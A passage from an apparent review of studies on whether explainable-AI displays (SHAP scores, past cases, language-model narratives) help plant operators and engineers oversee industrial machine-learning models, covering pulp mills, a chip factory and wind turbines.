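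The two studies also measured different things. Dix and colleagues wanted the explanations to help operators tell true anomalies from false alarms, but their interviews did not ask operators to do this or to predict the model's score. The display also ran on exported data instead of a live plant. The ratings show that operators saw a use for the ring chart after a brief demonstration by its developers. Operators in the Swedish trial also checked the high-scoring sensors first, so they might also have rated the matrix well for guiding their search. If the five operators at Boxberg had been asked to predict a hidden anomaly score, they might also have turned to familiar sensors.

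Agreement among all five operators is weaker evidence than it sounds. If only 55% of all operators ranked the ring chart first, five chosen at random would all do so about one time in 20. These five were not chosen at random, and they had all attended the same group presentation.

Some of the most popular parts of the display did not explain the model. The operators rated a list of alarms from the same period highly because it saved them from searching for the relevant ones. The researchers had doubted that the list would add anything, since the control system already shows every alarm. The operators also liked seeing similar past anomalies, provided that someone had found out what caused them. For example, a field operator's logbook entry about a coal mill that clogged two weeks earlier may suggest how to repair a current fault.

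The operators had the most doubts about the buttons for confirming or rejecting an anomaly. They worried about "chronic dissenters", colleagues who would reject every alert and so train the system to miss real faults. Reporting a model's errors is one of the overseer's four tasks, and these operators recognized that careless reports can make a good model worse. They also agreed that the AI should only alert them and never intervene on its own.

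### Past cases from the mill's own records

Operators' interest in similar past situations reflects how they already work. In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025) interviewed and observed ten operators at two Swedish plants before designing a second dashboard for pulp mills. When Kappa drifted, the operators plotted several related variables in one chart and looked back up to eight hours for an obvious deviation. If they found none, they went back weeks, months or a year to a time when the same variables had behaved similarly, and checked what had worked then.

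The new dashboard automated the second step. The operator sets a target range for Kappa, which was 27 to 32 in the trial. When the model forecasts a value outside this range, the software searches the training data for the five most similar past situations in which Kappa stayed within the range. It plots them alongside the current situation and shows the importance scores for both.

Zhang and colleagues call these past situations counterfactual explanations, but acknowledge that the situations do not show the smallest change that would have produced a different forecast. Their advantage is that they actually happened, whereas a computed counterfactual may be physically impossible.

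In February 2024, five operators at one plant tried the dashboard and answered a questionnaire:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Understood the past cases | Four of five gave 6 out of 7 |
| Understood the importance scores | All five gave 6 out of 7 |
| Which helped more in understanding the forecast? | Four chose the combination |
| Which helped in finding the right adjustment? | Three chose the past cases, one the combination |

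Although four operators had said that the combination helped most, nearly all the operators made heavy use of the panel for comparing past and present readings, and some relied mainly on the history. They also had to answer five factual questions. The example given is to find when a curve reaches its lowest or highest point, which checks whether someone can read the chart but not whether they know why the model made its forecast.

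The ratings for the importance scores are particularly hard to trust because the prototype gave some sensors the wrong names. The researchers discovered this too late to fix it and asked the operators to treat the dashboard as a mock-up. All five operators still rated their understanding of the scores at 6 out of 7. They may have understood what the bars were meant to represent, but they could not have checked whether the model was using sensible sensors.

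The past cases are also an incomplete check on the forecast, because the software showed only cases that ended within the target range. Suppose the records contain 50 situations much like today's, and Kappa left the range in 45 of them. A forecast that Kappa will leave the range is then very plausible, but the operator sees only the five cases that went well. To judge the forecast, she would need to see the most similar cases regardless of how they ended. Showing only the cases that went well makes more sense for finding an adjustment, which is what the operators mainly wanted them for.

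Several operators were dissatisfied when a past case did not closely match the current readings. They asked for dates, the source of each value (sensor or laboratory) and information about outside influences that sensors don't record. With these details, an operator can reject a misleading match, for instance because the mill was using a different kind of wood that month.

### Requests for what-if forecasts

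For *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed five pulp operators who had already used an unsuccessful explanation interface, then held workshops in which six operators helped design an interface. The operators considered an overview of the sensors behind each forecast essential. They had little interest in rating forecasts, which they thought helped the AI but not them. They wanted to drag a planned adjustment, or information the model lacked, such as moist wood chips, into the graph and see how the forecast changed.

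Three other operators then tried a clickable mock-up from their control room and liked it. One said that they do a lot of guessing today and could test their ideas this way. This is close to the direct querying that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and it shows how the forecast responds to a change, which importance scores cannot. But it also makes the causal misreading more dangerous. In the invented digester, two more units of cooking would raise the model's forecast by two but lower the real Kappa by two. A forecasting model trained on past operation needs a separate check before anyone uses it to choose adjustments.

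An experienced operator would probably notice a reversed response at once, which could make the tool valuable for finding faulty models. Nobody has tested this yet. Hashmati and colleagues used a mock-up with no working model behind it, so they could learn whether operators liked the idea but not whether operators would catch a wrong answer.

### What engineers ask for

Engineers have more time than operators and more reason to examine a whole model. For *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić (2026) interviewed four engineers at the chip manufacturer Infineon about virtual metrology. This is a kind of soft sensor that estimates properties such as film thickness from the machine's data. Two of the engineers were responsible for daily production and two developed new processes. None of the four used AI in routine production work.

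The production engineers wanted to know what was wrong and where to look for the error. They also wanted to see whether the inputs were within their limits and whether the system had noticed a repair, a changed recipe or a new product. The development engineers were more interested in how confident the model was, whether it had enough data for unusual cases, and how the product would change if they altered a parameter. The engineers suggested first running a model alongside the existing procedure and comparing the results, so that trust would depend on the model's record.

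No one asked for attribution scores, and Mević and Krivić see this as evidence of a mismatch between current methods and what practitioners need. The evidence is thin, because the interviews lasted about 15 minutes and included two questions on explanations, and no one was shown an example. People who have never seen a SHAP chart are unlikely to request one. The production engineers also wanted to know where to look, which is very similar to what the Boxberg operators liked about their ring chart. With two people in each role, the differences between roles could be differences between individuals, as Mević and Krivić partly concede by calling their findings exploratory.

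Other interviews also point to differences between operators and engineers, though not always the same ones. In *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022), two people at a factory that makes edge bands said that graphs and dashboards are of no use to machine operators. One of them, a process engineer who had started as an operator, said that process engineers would want to analyse everything that went wrong, as well as the model in general. The Boxberg operators, however, follow signal curves all day and clearly find graphs useful, so job title alone is a poor guide to choosing a display.

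The same process engineer objected to tailoring explanations to each operator, because team leaders and engineers who come to the machine to help would face a screen they do not recognise. Mević and Krivić propose separate interfaces for each role, which could cause the same problem when an operator and an engineer have to discuss the same alert.

Decker, Gross and colleagues at Siemens reached a similar view of the methods themselves after interviewing people in many roles and industries. In *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023), they found that most methods serve data scientists who are evaluating a model, and that other users still need help interpreting the results. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory workers, goes further and says that floor operators can rarely act on attributions. That is fair for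 a fatigue score or a Kappa forecast, but too sweeping for anomalies, where the operator can start with the top-ranked sensor.

### Where to look, and whether the model is sound

The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook based on three years of work with eight industrial use cases, reaches much the same conclusion about what operators can and cannot get from explanations. It recommends combining several kinds of explanation, especially past cases and other context. It also notes that importance scores often reflect correlations, whereas operators think in terms of causes.

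A later dashboard for Boliden's flotation process follows this advice. Its main elements are similar past situations, sensor plots, a band showing the uncertainty of the forecast, and a choice of models. The operators found the sensor overview more useful than the list of models. Past curves drawn over current ones confused some operators, and not everyone understood the uncertainty band, so three rounds of design had not solved the problem with accuracy bands seen in the first trial. An operator who cannot read the model's uncertainty lacks one of the few direct signs that a forecast may be unreliable.

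The guidebook also reports that designers treat the model and the explanation method as separate, while operators often do not. An operator who sees a nonsensical explanation may then reject a good forecast, as participants in the chocolate experiment did when a box marked the wrong bar. Users of a prototype for inspecting electronics thought that an unclear or incorrect heatmap could indicate that the model had analysed the image incorrectly, and suggested that developers add such images to the training data. Such heatmaps could help developers choose images for review, but they are a less safe reason to overrule the model.

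None of these studies establishes whether operators can recognise an unsound model. The closest evidence is from the first trial, where some participants said they understood the importance matrix but disagreed with which sensors the model prioritised. A domain expert would raise the same objection to a model that relied on the wrong inputs. Zhang and colleagues treat the disagreement as a mismatch between the explanation and the operators' way of thinking, and do not report whether anyone checked if the operators were right.

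In EXPLAIN's life cycle, domain experts review a model's reasoning before release and could raise such objections then. The EXPLAIN Project also advises researchers to steer operators back to the explanation when they start discussing the process, because this can distract from the evaluation. That may suit a usability test but is risky in a review. In the flotation trial, for example, the researchers learned about the missing sensors only by asking operators what they normally look at.

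If the researchers had not mentioned the wrong sensor names in the February 2024 trial of past cases, they could have counted how many operators noticed that the readings did not fit the labels. A mill could run that test deliberately on a prototype with no connection to the digester, by swapping the names of two sensors or training the model on data from a faulty sensor. The test would take one session per operator. Unlike a satisfaction score, it would show whether the people expected to oversee the model can tell when something is wrong with it.

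## Use of explanations in working plants

In published accounts from working plants, engineers have used SHAP values to improve a production process, and data scientists have used explanations to debug their models. None of the accounts below describes plant staff discovering a faulty model through an explanation. Engineers add a lot of their own knowledge to a ranked list of measurements, and it is hard to tell whether explanations improve decisions once a model is in use.

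### A chip factory that rerouted its wafers

The most detailed account comes from Hitachi ABB Power Grids in Lenzburg, Switzerland, which makes semiconductors for power transmission and transport. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, describe how they looked for the causes of defective transistor chips there. (Senoner later led the heatmap experiment at Siemens.)

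The chips go through 200 production steps, and only the final electrical test shows which of them work. The factory had 3,614 measurements for each of 1,197 past batches, along with the batch's yield, the share of chips that passed. The company rescaled the yields to keep the true values confidential, so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best 100, with an average of 82.1.

The search for causes went as follows:

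1. The researchers trained a model made of decision trees to estimate a batch's yield from its measurements. On 240 batches it had not seen, its average error was 6.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the best linear model and 9.1 for always guessing the average.
2. They computed SHAP values for every measurement in every batch, averaged their sizes over the batches and added up the averages within each production step.
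3. Two steps came out on top. One was an implantation step, which introduces impurities into the silicon to change its conductivity (4.18 points). The other was an etching step, which removes material from the surface (2.30 points). For 159 of the 200 steps, the total was below 0.1.
4. Process engineers worked out what the factory could change. Nobody could set the measurements in these two steps directly, but the engineers suggested that they depended on which machine did the work. The factory had three machines for the implantation step and four for the etching step.
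5. The researchers averaged the SHAP values by machine. The best implantation machine averaged +2.4 points and the other two −11.4 and −13.4. The four etching machines ranged from +1.6 to −13.5.

The company then split a new batch of 24 wafers, the thin slices of silicon that carry the chips, into four groups of six. The groups differed only in their machines at the two steps:

| Rescaled yield | Worst etching machine | Best etching machine |
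|---|---|---|
| **Worst implantation machine** | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| **Best implantation machine** | 50.6 | 86.0 |

The choice of machines clearly matters, but the table does not match the SHAP ranking. If we divide the gain of 47.8 points as in the pump example, about 6 points go to the implantation machine and 41 to the etching machine, yet SHAP had ranked the implantation step first. Senoner and colleagues explain that the factory had used its worst implantation machines more often than its worst etching machines, so the implantation step accounted for more of the variation across past batches. A manager who can make only one change needs to know that the ranking measures past variation, not the gain for the next batch.

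### What happened to yield losses

The study's main result is a 21.7% reduction in yield loss. It compares the six wafers that took the best route, which scored 86.0 on the rescaled measure, with the average of the earlier batches, which was 82.1. The difference of 3.9 points is smaller than the standard deviation between batches, 12.3, so one good batch could produce it by chance.

The comparison within the new batch is much better evidence that the machines matter, because everything else was equal. But it overstates what the factory could gain, because the control group went through the worst machine at both steps, a route that most earlier batches had probably avoided. SHAP values average roughly zero over all batches, so if the value is +2.4 for one implantation machine and about −12 for the others, about five in six batches must already have used the best one.

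The company later applied the method to a different chip with an unexplained low yield. The model pointed to two etching steps, and the engineers changed both. Yield loss was 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than from February to June. This result comes from ordinary production rather than six wafers, but there was no control group. The company had also chosen the chip for its poor yield, and a low yield often improves somewhat without any intervention.

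A plain list of average yields by machine might have exposed the same bad machines as SHAP. Among the 240 batches kept out of training, those that had gone through both of the best machines scored 22.7 points higher than the rest. However, the linear model tried for comparison missed the etching step, and a single decision tree failed to identify one of the bad etching machines.

### Learning about a process instead of supervising a model

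The Lenzburg factory used the model only to find patterns in old records. It already knew the yield of every batch, so nobody had to accept or reject a prediction. Data scientists computed and interpreted the SHAP values, and a misleading ranking would have led only to a failed experiment. When an operator follows a wrong forecast during a shift, the harm is not limited in this way. The study is therefore not evidence that engineers can oversee a model.

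The study is good evidence of what engineers add to an explanation. The ranking listed measurements that no one could adjust, and the engineers used them to work out which machines to choose. After the experiment, the company's experts also suggested why some machines did badly. They said that the two poor implantation machines tended to shed particles onto the wafers, and that the loading mechanism of one type of etching machine scratched the wafers at four positions. The SHAP charts did not show these causes. But the experts suggested them after seeing the results, and people can often find a plausible reason for a result they already know.

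*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* describes a fatigue monitor for factory workers whose developers used SHAP to identify heart rate and chest movement as the main predictors of fatigue among 43 workers. The dashboard displayed a fatigue score but gave supervisors no way to work out from it what to change at the workstation.

The chip study also shows the limits of expert knowledge. Hitachi ABB confirmed that its usual methods of correlation analysis and expert judgement had not identified the two etching steps behind the later improvement. If its experts had reviewed the model beforehand and rejected it for emphasising steps they considered harmless, they would have discarded a correct finding. When a model and an expert disagree about a process, a factory can often run an experiment to settle the matter.

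Experts remain essential for problems that the records do not show. Senoner and colleagues give the example of an oven that always runs at the same wrong temperature. Because the temperature never varies, no model can learn that it matters. The method can also miss poor material from a supplier if nobody has measured its properties.

### Brake pads and "bridge" staff

ScottishPower Renewables and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have worked on a model that makes live predictions of when a wind turbine's brake pad will wear out early. Sending technicians up to look is expensive and potentially dangerous, but a missed failure stops the turbine. *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the model, which uses around 1,400 features, including component temperatures and vibration readings.

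The people who climb the turbine are the last in a chain:

- The Monitoring and Analysis team, which specialises in data science for turbines, spots a problem with the model's help and writes a summary with explanations.
- The Operations and Maintenance team, the main users of the explanations, reads the summary and decides what to do.
- The site team at the wind farm investigates and may call in a contractor for the repair.

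Zytek and colleagues call people like the first team "bridges" because they work between the developers and the domain experts. Social scientists had the same role in an earlier project on child-welfare screening. Bridges know what the model is for and where it tends to fail, they try out displays before anyone else sees them, and they have time for meetings that a maintenance engineer would have to miss. Zytek and colleagues compare them to product managers in software companies.

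Such staff partly solve the problem of explaining models to people without machine-learning training, since someone with that training reads the charts first. But they can also introduce errors. In the paper's example summary, the model predicts a brake-pad failure "because of" a rise in the brake caliper's temperature. An engineer could easily conclude that the heat caused the wear. The Swedish pulp and mine operators made this mistake when reading a chart, whereas here the mistake would already be written into the summary.

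The site team is the first to learn whether the model was right. If a technician checks a brake pad after a warning and finds it intact, the model's output was wrong, and five such findings in a row may mean that the model is faulty. The company loses its best evidence about the model's errors if these findings don't reach the people who can repair it. Zytek and colleagues describe how a warning reaches the site but not how the technician's findings get back to those people.

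The bridges also influenced what the displays contain. The team had planned to list the SHAP contributions for each prediction. At their collaborators' request, the researchers added a page of similar past turbine readings with their outcomes, and an overall ranking of features. Unlike the importance scores in the Swedish trial, this ranking shows the direction of each feature's effect.

### Measuring effects after deployment

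Zytek and colleagues argue that tracking results in live use may be the only way to learn whether an explanation display makes a difference. Formal experiments take up staff time, often outside working hours, and leave out many of the complications of real decisions. The team therefore planned to collect data for one to three months after introducing the displays and compare it with data from similar past periods. The paper describes work in progress and reports no results.

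It considers three measures: turbine downtime, the number of brake-pad failures compared with the number of inspections, and the share of warnings that lead to further investigation. Downtime has too many other causes to be a useful measure. Failures are closest to the goal but rare, at about one a month across all turbines. At that rate, 37% of months would have no failures even if the displays had no effect. The company would need roughly four years of data before the change and four years after it to detect reliably that failures had halved.

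The third measure is a poor indicator of oversight, although the researchers consider it a promising compromise because it is easy to track and, in their view, reflects the quality of decisions. A persuasive chart will lead engineers to investigate more warnings whether or not the warnings are right, and a drop in investigations could mean that engineers are dismissing false alarms or ignoring real ones.

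Costs show why the difference matters. Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025), in *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*, derive a simple rule for a plant that acts on every warning. If preventive maintenance costs *m* and a failure costs *f*, the model saves money when

$$\frac{m}{f} < \text{share of warnings that are correct}.$$

In this framework, an explanation saves money on maintenance, for example by directing the crew to the right part. Hughes and colleagues apply the framework to models that are readable by design but less accurate. For one engine fault, 65% of a readable model's warnings were correct, compared with almost all of a neural network's. The readable model would have to cut maintenance costs by about 35% to be as cost-efficient as the neural network. A post-hoc explanation leaves the accurate model in place, so it only has to save enough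 to cover its own cost.

The rule leaves out oversight because it assumes that nobody rejects a warning. In a hypothetical case with oversight, a turbine model gives 100 warnings, of which 20 are correct. Maintenance costs 10 units and a failure costs 100. Engineers study the explanations and dismiss 45 warnings, 40 of them false and 5 correct. Avoiding the 40 unnecessary jobs saves 400 units. Each of the 5 failures they let happen costs 90 units more than preventing it would have, or 450 in total. Although 89% of the dismissals were right, the company is 50 units worse off than if it had acted on every warning.

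A company can judge its engineers' oversight only if it knows which dismissed warnings were correct. It could find out by inspecting a random sample of those warnings. It could also give explanations to engineers at some wind farms and only the model's score to engineers at others, which would separate the effect of the explanations from that of the model.

### Who uses explanations in practice

In 2020, Umang Bhatt and colleagues published *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, a study of organisations in fields such as finance, insurance and content moderation. According to a summary of its 50 interviews by Decker and colleagues at Siemens, developers increasingly used explanations to trace errors in their models, while other people gained nothing from them.

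In its own 2023 study, the Siemens group looked for the same pattern in industry through 36 interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with people at Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. Data scientists were the largest group (the paper gives their number as 19 in one place and 11 in another), and only one interviewee was a domain expert. The study is therefore good evidence of how data scientists use explanations but very weak evidence of how plant staff could use them.

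Data scientists who favoured explanations used heatmaps, LIME and Grad-CAM to find errors and their causes. Others doubted that the methods would work on complex models and relied on performance figures alone. Explanations also helped in conversations with domain experts when phrased in terms the experts knew. They helped data scientists judge whether a model had learned meaningful relationships, but often not whether it was ready for use, which also depends on how the model behaves when conditions change.

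The interviewees disagreed about who should monitor a model once it is running. Some named automation engineers, service technicians or operators. Others thought only data scientists could do it, and some would monitor just a business figure such as throughput and look at the model when that figure fell. The data scientists tended to dislike taking responsibility for their models because they found them hard to test. If neither the developers nor the plant staff feel responsible for a running model, nobody has the job of reading its explanations, so better explanations will not help.

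Two later reports suggest that explanations had not become a routine tool for plant staff. The EXPLAIN Project surveyed commercial software for its guidebook of May 2025. It found that the explanation tools from large technology companies are general-purpose and lack industry-specific expertise. Products made for plants, such as TrendMiner and Seeq, are easier for process engineers to use but do little to explain a model's output.

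The four Infineon engineers whom Mević and Krivić interviewed still relied on conventional statistics and manual checks when film thickness drifted. Some knew of a company-wide AI tool, but it was not part of their daily work. SHAP is well established in research on their kind of soft sensor, so a method can be common in research without being used in the plant. Interviews with four engineers and one market overview are too little evidence to establish how many plants use explanations. A count of such plants would be more useful than more interviews about what people would like.

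### How rarely researchers test with users

Most papers on explanation methods don't test them with people. Meike Nauta and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced such a method at major AI conferences. One in five of these papers evaluated the method with users, and one in three offered only examples that looked convincing. In 2025, Ashley Suh and colleagues searched 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability and identified 128 (0.7%) with some form of human study.

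The two figures differ mainly because Nauta's group read papers that proposed a new method, whereas Suh's group started from every paper that used certain words, including many that merely apply SHAP to a dataset. A keyword search also misses user studies described in other terms, so 0.7% is probably too low. Even one in five is not much for methods meant to help people understand. Few of the heatmap studies that Romy Müller reviewed involved domain experts.

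*Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), a systematic review from Coventry University and others, covers 63 journal articles, published between 2019 and early 2025, on systems meant to involve people. The abstract does not state how many of the articles measured maintenance staff's decisions, and an article can call a system "human in the loop" without testing it with people. Pashami and colleagues concluded in 2023 that most explainability research in predictive maintenance had stopped at calculating feature importance, and that such explanations are "rarely helpful in practice". They also found very little work on anomaly detection, which they call the most widely used approach in the field.

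Testing with plant staff is hard to organise. The EXPLAIN Project, which had 15 partners, reports that experienced domain experts are much harder to recruit than consumers, and that operators in some industries are too busy during a shift to take part in trials. These difficulties explain why trials with operators are small, but not why so many papers open with a claim to help operators and then report only a model's accuracy.

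### Publication habits and vendor claims

The lack of documented cases in which plant staff caught a faulty model is weak evidence that they never do. Suppose an inspector notices that a heatmap marks chalk rings instead of defects. The developers would retrain the model before release, the company would have no reason to tell its competitors, and a journal would probably not consider the episode a result. Data scientists say that they find errors with explanations, and some of them may have been working with a domain expert when they did. But a company cannot rely on unrecorded successes when it decides whether its technicians are an adequate safeguard.

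Failed uses of explanations are likely to go unreported. A plant that switches off an unhelpful display seldom publishes a paper about it, and the people who report on a deployment are usually those who built the system. Published results therefore probably make explanations look more useful than they are on average.

Public accounts can also make results seem better supported than they are. ETH Board's *Improving quality through artificial intelligence*, a text for the general public, credits the Lenzburg method with cutting defective products by over 50% "in one experiment". In the paper, the experiment produced the 21.7% reduction, and the reduction of over 50% came from the later rollout, which had no control group. A plant manager who reads only the public text will think the experiment produced the larger reduction.

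Vendors make broader claims with less evidence. ClickMaint, which sells maintenance-management software, promises on its web page *Explainable AI CMMS* that detailed reports on each alert will earn "technicians' trust". Trust doesn't show that technicians can catch wrong alerts, so a buyer should ask how many they rejected with and without the reports.

The same page makes a more useful suggestion, to let technicians confirm, reject or annotate each alert in the software. If technicians also recorded what they found on opening the machine, the plant could check each rejection against the state of the equipment, which would guard against the careless rejections that the Boxberg operators feared. The plant would also have a record of wrong alerts that its staff caught and correct ones that they dismissed.

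## Tests of plain-language, interactive and training aids

Developers can try to make attribution scores more useful by putting them into words, adding context or similar cases, letting people ask questions, or training the people who read them. Most tests of these aids measure whether people like or understand an explanation. Only a few tests, none of them with plant staff, count how often people catch a wrong output, and their results differ sharply. For instance, well-chosen examples helped, while a chatbot led people to abandon correct answers of their own.

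### How a language model turns scores into text

A developer gives a language model the pump's failure score, its sensor readings and their SHAP values, and asks for a plain explanation. The answer might begin, "The risk of failure is high, mainly because of high vibration and, to a lesser extent, high temperature." This only restates the failure score and SHAP values. The answer might continue, "This suggests a worn bearing, so check the lubrication." The scores don't support that sentence, which may come from maintenance manuals the developer supplied or from general knowledge about pumps. The advice may be good, but the technician can't tell which sentences describe the failure model.

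Even restating an explanation in plain language can introduce errors. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compares texts by several language models with the SHAP scores they were meant to describe. Every model stated at least 90% of the feature values correctly on every dataset, but some got the direction of an effect wrong. In data on credit applicants, 43% of these direction errors involved three entries that sound bad but had counted in the applicant's favour, such as a "critical" credit history. The strongest models tested mostly handled such cases correctly.

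These errors matter for oversight because they occur where a model behaves unexpectedly. For example, the invented digester model had learned the effect of cooking on Kappa backwards. A sentence saying so would alarm an operator, but a language model that changes the sentence to fit common knowledge about cooking removes the evidence of the fault.

Software can catch some of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a second step extracts the features, values and directions from the draft, compares them with the SHAP table and sends any mismatches back for correction. This catches a reversed direction, but it cannot verify the advice about lubrication because the table contains no causes or repairs.

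### Fluent text and unreliable forecasts

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether well-written explanations help with actual tasks. Their forecasting model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks, the week number and the number of public holidays. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, explained 60 forecasts in words. The same two models then stood in for human readers in five experiments, each of which compared answers with and without the text. Four of the experiments gave these results:

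| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the forecast reacts to changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a sound forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

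Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. For that test, the researchers lowered the past consumption figures in cold months, raised them in warm months, and recomputed the forecasts and SHAP values. The texts then described the corrupted figures as if they made sense.

The last two rows come from the same task. Without text, the judges flagged 5% of the sound forecasts and 30% of the corrupted ones. With text, they flagged 1.7% and 15%. The signal detection measure *d′*, which separates the ability to tell good forecasts from bad from the overall willingness to object, hardly changed (about 1.12 without text and 1.09 with it). The text therefore seems to have made the judges less willing to object without much affecting their ability to discriminate. This calculation is rough because it rests on only ten false alarms. Either way, more bad forecasts would get through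 in a plant.

The remaining experiment repeated the first task and added swapped texts, which described a different week. The judges were right in 45.0% of cases without text, 47.9% with the matching text and 45.8% with a swapped text. These differences are not significant. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without text, 3.95 with the matching text and 3.90 with a swapped text.

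Language models are a poor substitute for plant staff here. An operator who knows it is January would probably notice summer-level consumption, and newer language models might also detect it. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would reassure people even more easily, but their experiment can't test this.

### A language model with a knowledge graph

A language model is less likely to invent facts if it can look them up. *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (Bayer, Lohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a robot arm that places screws into holes at different angles. One model predicts whether the screw will go in. A knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, records the tasks, datasets, hardware, prediction models and their explanations. When a user asks a question, GPT-4o picks a starting point in the graph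 and follows the links until it has enough information to answer.

Twenty people with professional AI experience rated the answers, once in the role of a developer and once in the role of a worker. Ratings were medium to high in both roles, but slightly lower and more varied in the worker role, where ratings for length fell as the questions became more complex. Some participants found unexplained technical terms confusing in the worker role, and they generally wanted a short summary before the details.

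The ratings show what AI professionals think would bother a worker. A screw-station operator knows the robot well but may never have heard of a random forest, so the real difference could be larger or involve something else. The researchers also checked that every answer was correct before showing it, so the ratings measure approval of the wording. They can't show whether a worker would notice a false answer, or support the paper's claim that such explanations lead to better decisions in manufacturing.

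A separate test with 24 difficult questions revealed false or overconfident answers. When asked which task was easier, the system answered that picking up screws was easier than placing them, partly because the graph contained no prediction models for picking, although this gap in the records did not show that picking was easier. The system also often offered guidance for actions it could not carry out. Its facts were mostly sound on well-defined questions.

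### Fixed sentences and a pump chart at Strathclyde

Amin, Brown and colleagues at the University of Strathclyde generate explanations with fixed rules instead of a language model, so the program cannot invent a fault such as a worn bearing. They developed the method with nuclear power stations in mind and described it in *A Case-study Led Investigation of Explainable AI (XAI) to Support Deployment* (2022). For each feature, the program checks whether the SHAP value is positive or negative and whether the reading is above or below its average, then fills in a sentence. In a gas turbine example, a temperature of 11.37 degrees is "low" and raises the predicted power output.

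*Bridging the Gap*, a doctoral thesis (Amin, 2026), presents a visual aid for engineers who look after feed-water pumps in a power plant. The model uses the flow, the pressure the pump adds and the previous position of the pump's thrust bearing to forecast the bearing's position, whose changes indicate wear. The program marks each operating point on a pump curve, the diagram of pressure against flow that pump engineers use every day. A point is red if its SHAP values sum to more than zero, green if less than zero, and cyan if exactly zero.

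The familiar diagram is an advantage, but red means only that a forecast is above average, because SHAP values add up to the forecast's difference from the average. A program could colour the points without calculating any SHAP values, so the colours do not explain the model.

The thesis also shows how easily people misread the scores. It correctly notes that a higher previous bearing position goes with a higher forecast, but then takes a negative SHAP value for the same feature as a sign that a higher position would lower the forecast. These statements contradict each other because the model is a linear regression, in which a feature's effect has the same direction everywhere. The negative value means only that the position was below average.

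Amin did not test the text or the chart with users, because condition-monitoring specialists are few and could not spare the time. Amin instead compared the colours with ones derived from the pump affinity laws, which relate a pump's speed to its flow, pressure and power use. The two agreed for 71% of the points, whereas colouring half the points red and half green at random would give 50% agreement. The colours depend only on the forecast, so this comparison checks the forecasts. Whether engineers understand the explanations remains unknown.

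### Added context

*Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) tested two additions to SHAP scores with 80 people who knew little about AI or insurance. Participants had to explain to a fictional customer how a model had set the price of her car insurance. The first addition provided context through an introduction to the model, an insurance expert's note on why each feature matters, and a card stating that the model does not use gender. The second let people re-sort the features and see the price for other feature values.

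| Display | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| With context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Adding context and adding exploration each significantly raised satisfaction. Context also raised the number of correct answers by 1.15 on average, though this effect narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), and exploration did not raise it. People were most satisfied with the display that had both, but those who had only the context answered more questions correctly. Bove and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment, interaction instead improved understanding but not satisfaction.

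The questions tested whether people could read the explanation, for example by asking whether a feature had affected this customer's price. Participants did not have to judge whether the price was wrong. In a plant, an expert's note could make a faulty model look sound, because the same note appears whatever the model has learned. For example, the note "Cooking time affects Kappa" would still be true next to the digester model that had learned the effect backwards.

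The card about gender may be the most useful idea for an industrial plant. At the Boliden mine, a list of inputs the model does not use could have revealed the missing sensors immediately.

### Typical examples instead of the most similar ones

Ford and Keane measured error detection directly. They showed 98 English speakers handwritten digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India, with a neural network's answer for each. Half of the 36 answers were wrong. The participants could not read the script, so they had to judge each answer by comparing the digit with three examples from the class the network had chosen.

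One group saw the examples most similar to the digit. These can hide an error, because if the network misclassifies a sloppy 7 as a 4, the program finds similarly sloppy 4s, which make the answer look plausible. The other group saw examples chosen by feature-guided neighbour selection, which uses LIME and a related method for whole models to identify the parts of the image that matter for each class. It then picks examples that resemble a typical member of the class in those parts, so the sloppy 7 looks out of place next to three clear 4s.

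People who saw typical examples judged 70% of the answers correctly, compared with 65% in the other group, a difference of about two digits out of 36. They were also faster, taking 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7. They rated the network's wrong answers as less likely to be correct (2.49 instead of 2.83 on a scale from 1 to 5), while both groups rated its correct answers almost the same. Trust, satisfaction and perceived helpfulness did not differ significantly, so a questionnaire on these measures would not have shown the improvement.

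The experiment had no group without examples, so it shows only that one selection of examples works better than another. Clean images of digits are also far simpler than vibration signals. Still, the idea would be easy to try in a plant. A display could show three textbook cases of bearing damage next to a warning of that damage, instead of the three most similar past alerts. Technicians might then dismiss real faults that look unusual.

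### Conversational assistants

A chat interface might help people who don't know which chart to consult. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested one with 306 people recruited online, most of them without a background in machine learning. For each of ten loan applications, participants made a decision, saw the answer of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their decision.

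One group saw only the AI's answer. The others could also consult five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if queries. The explanations came through a dashboard, a scripted chat with buttons, a scripted chat that referred back to the person's own reasons, or a free conversation with a language model.

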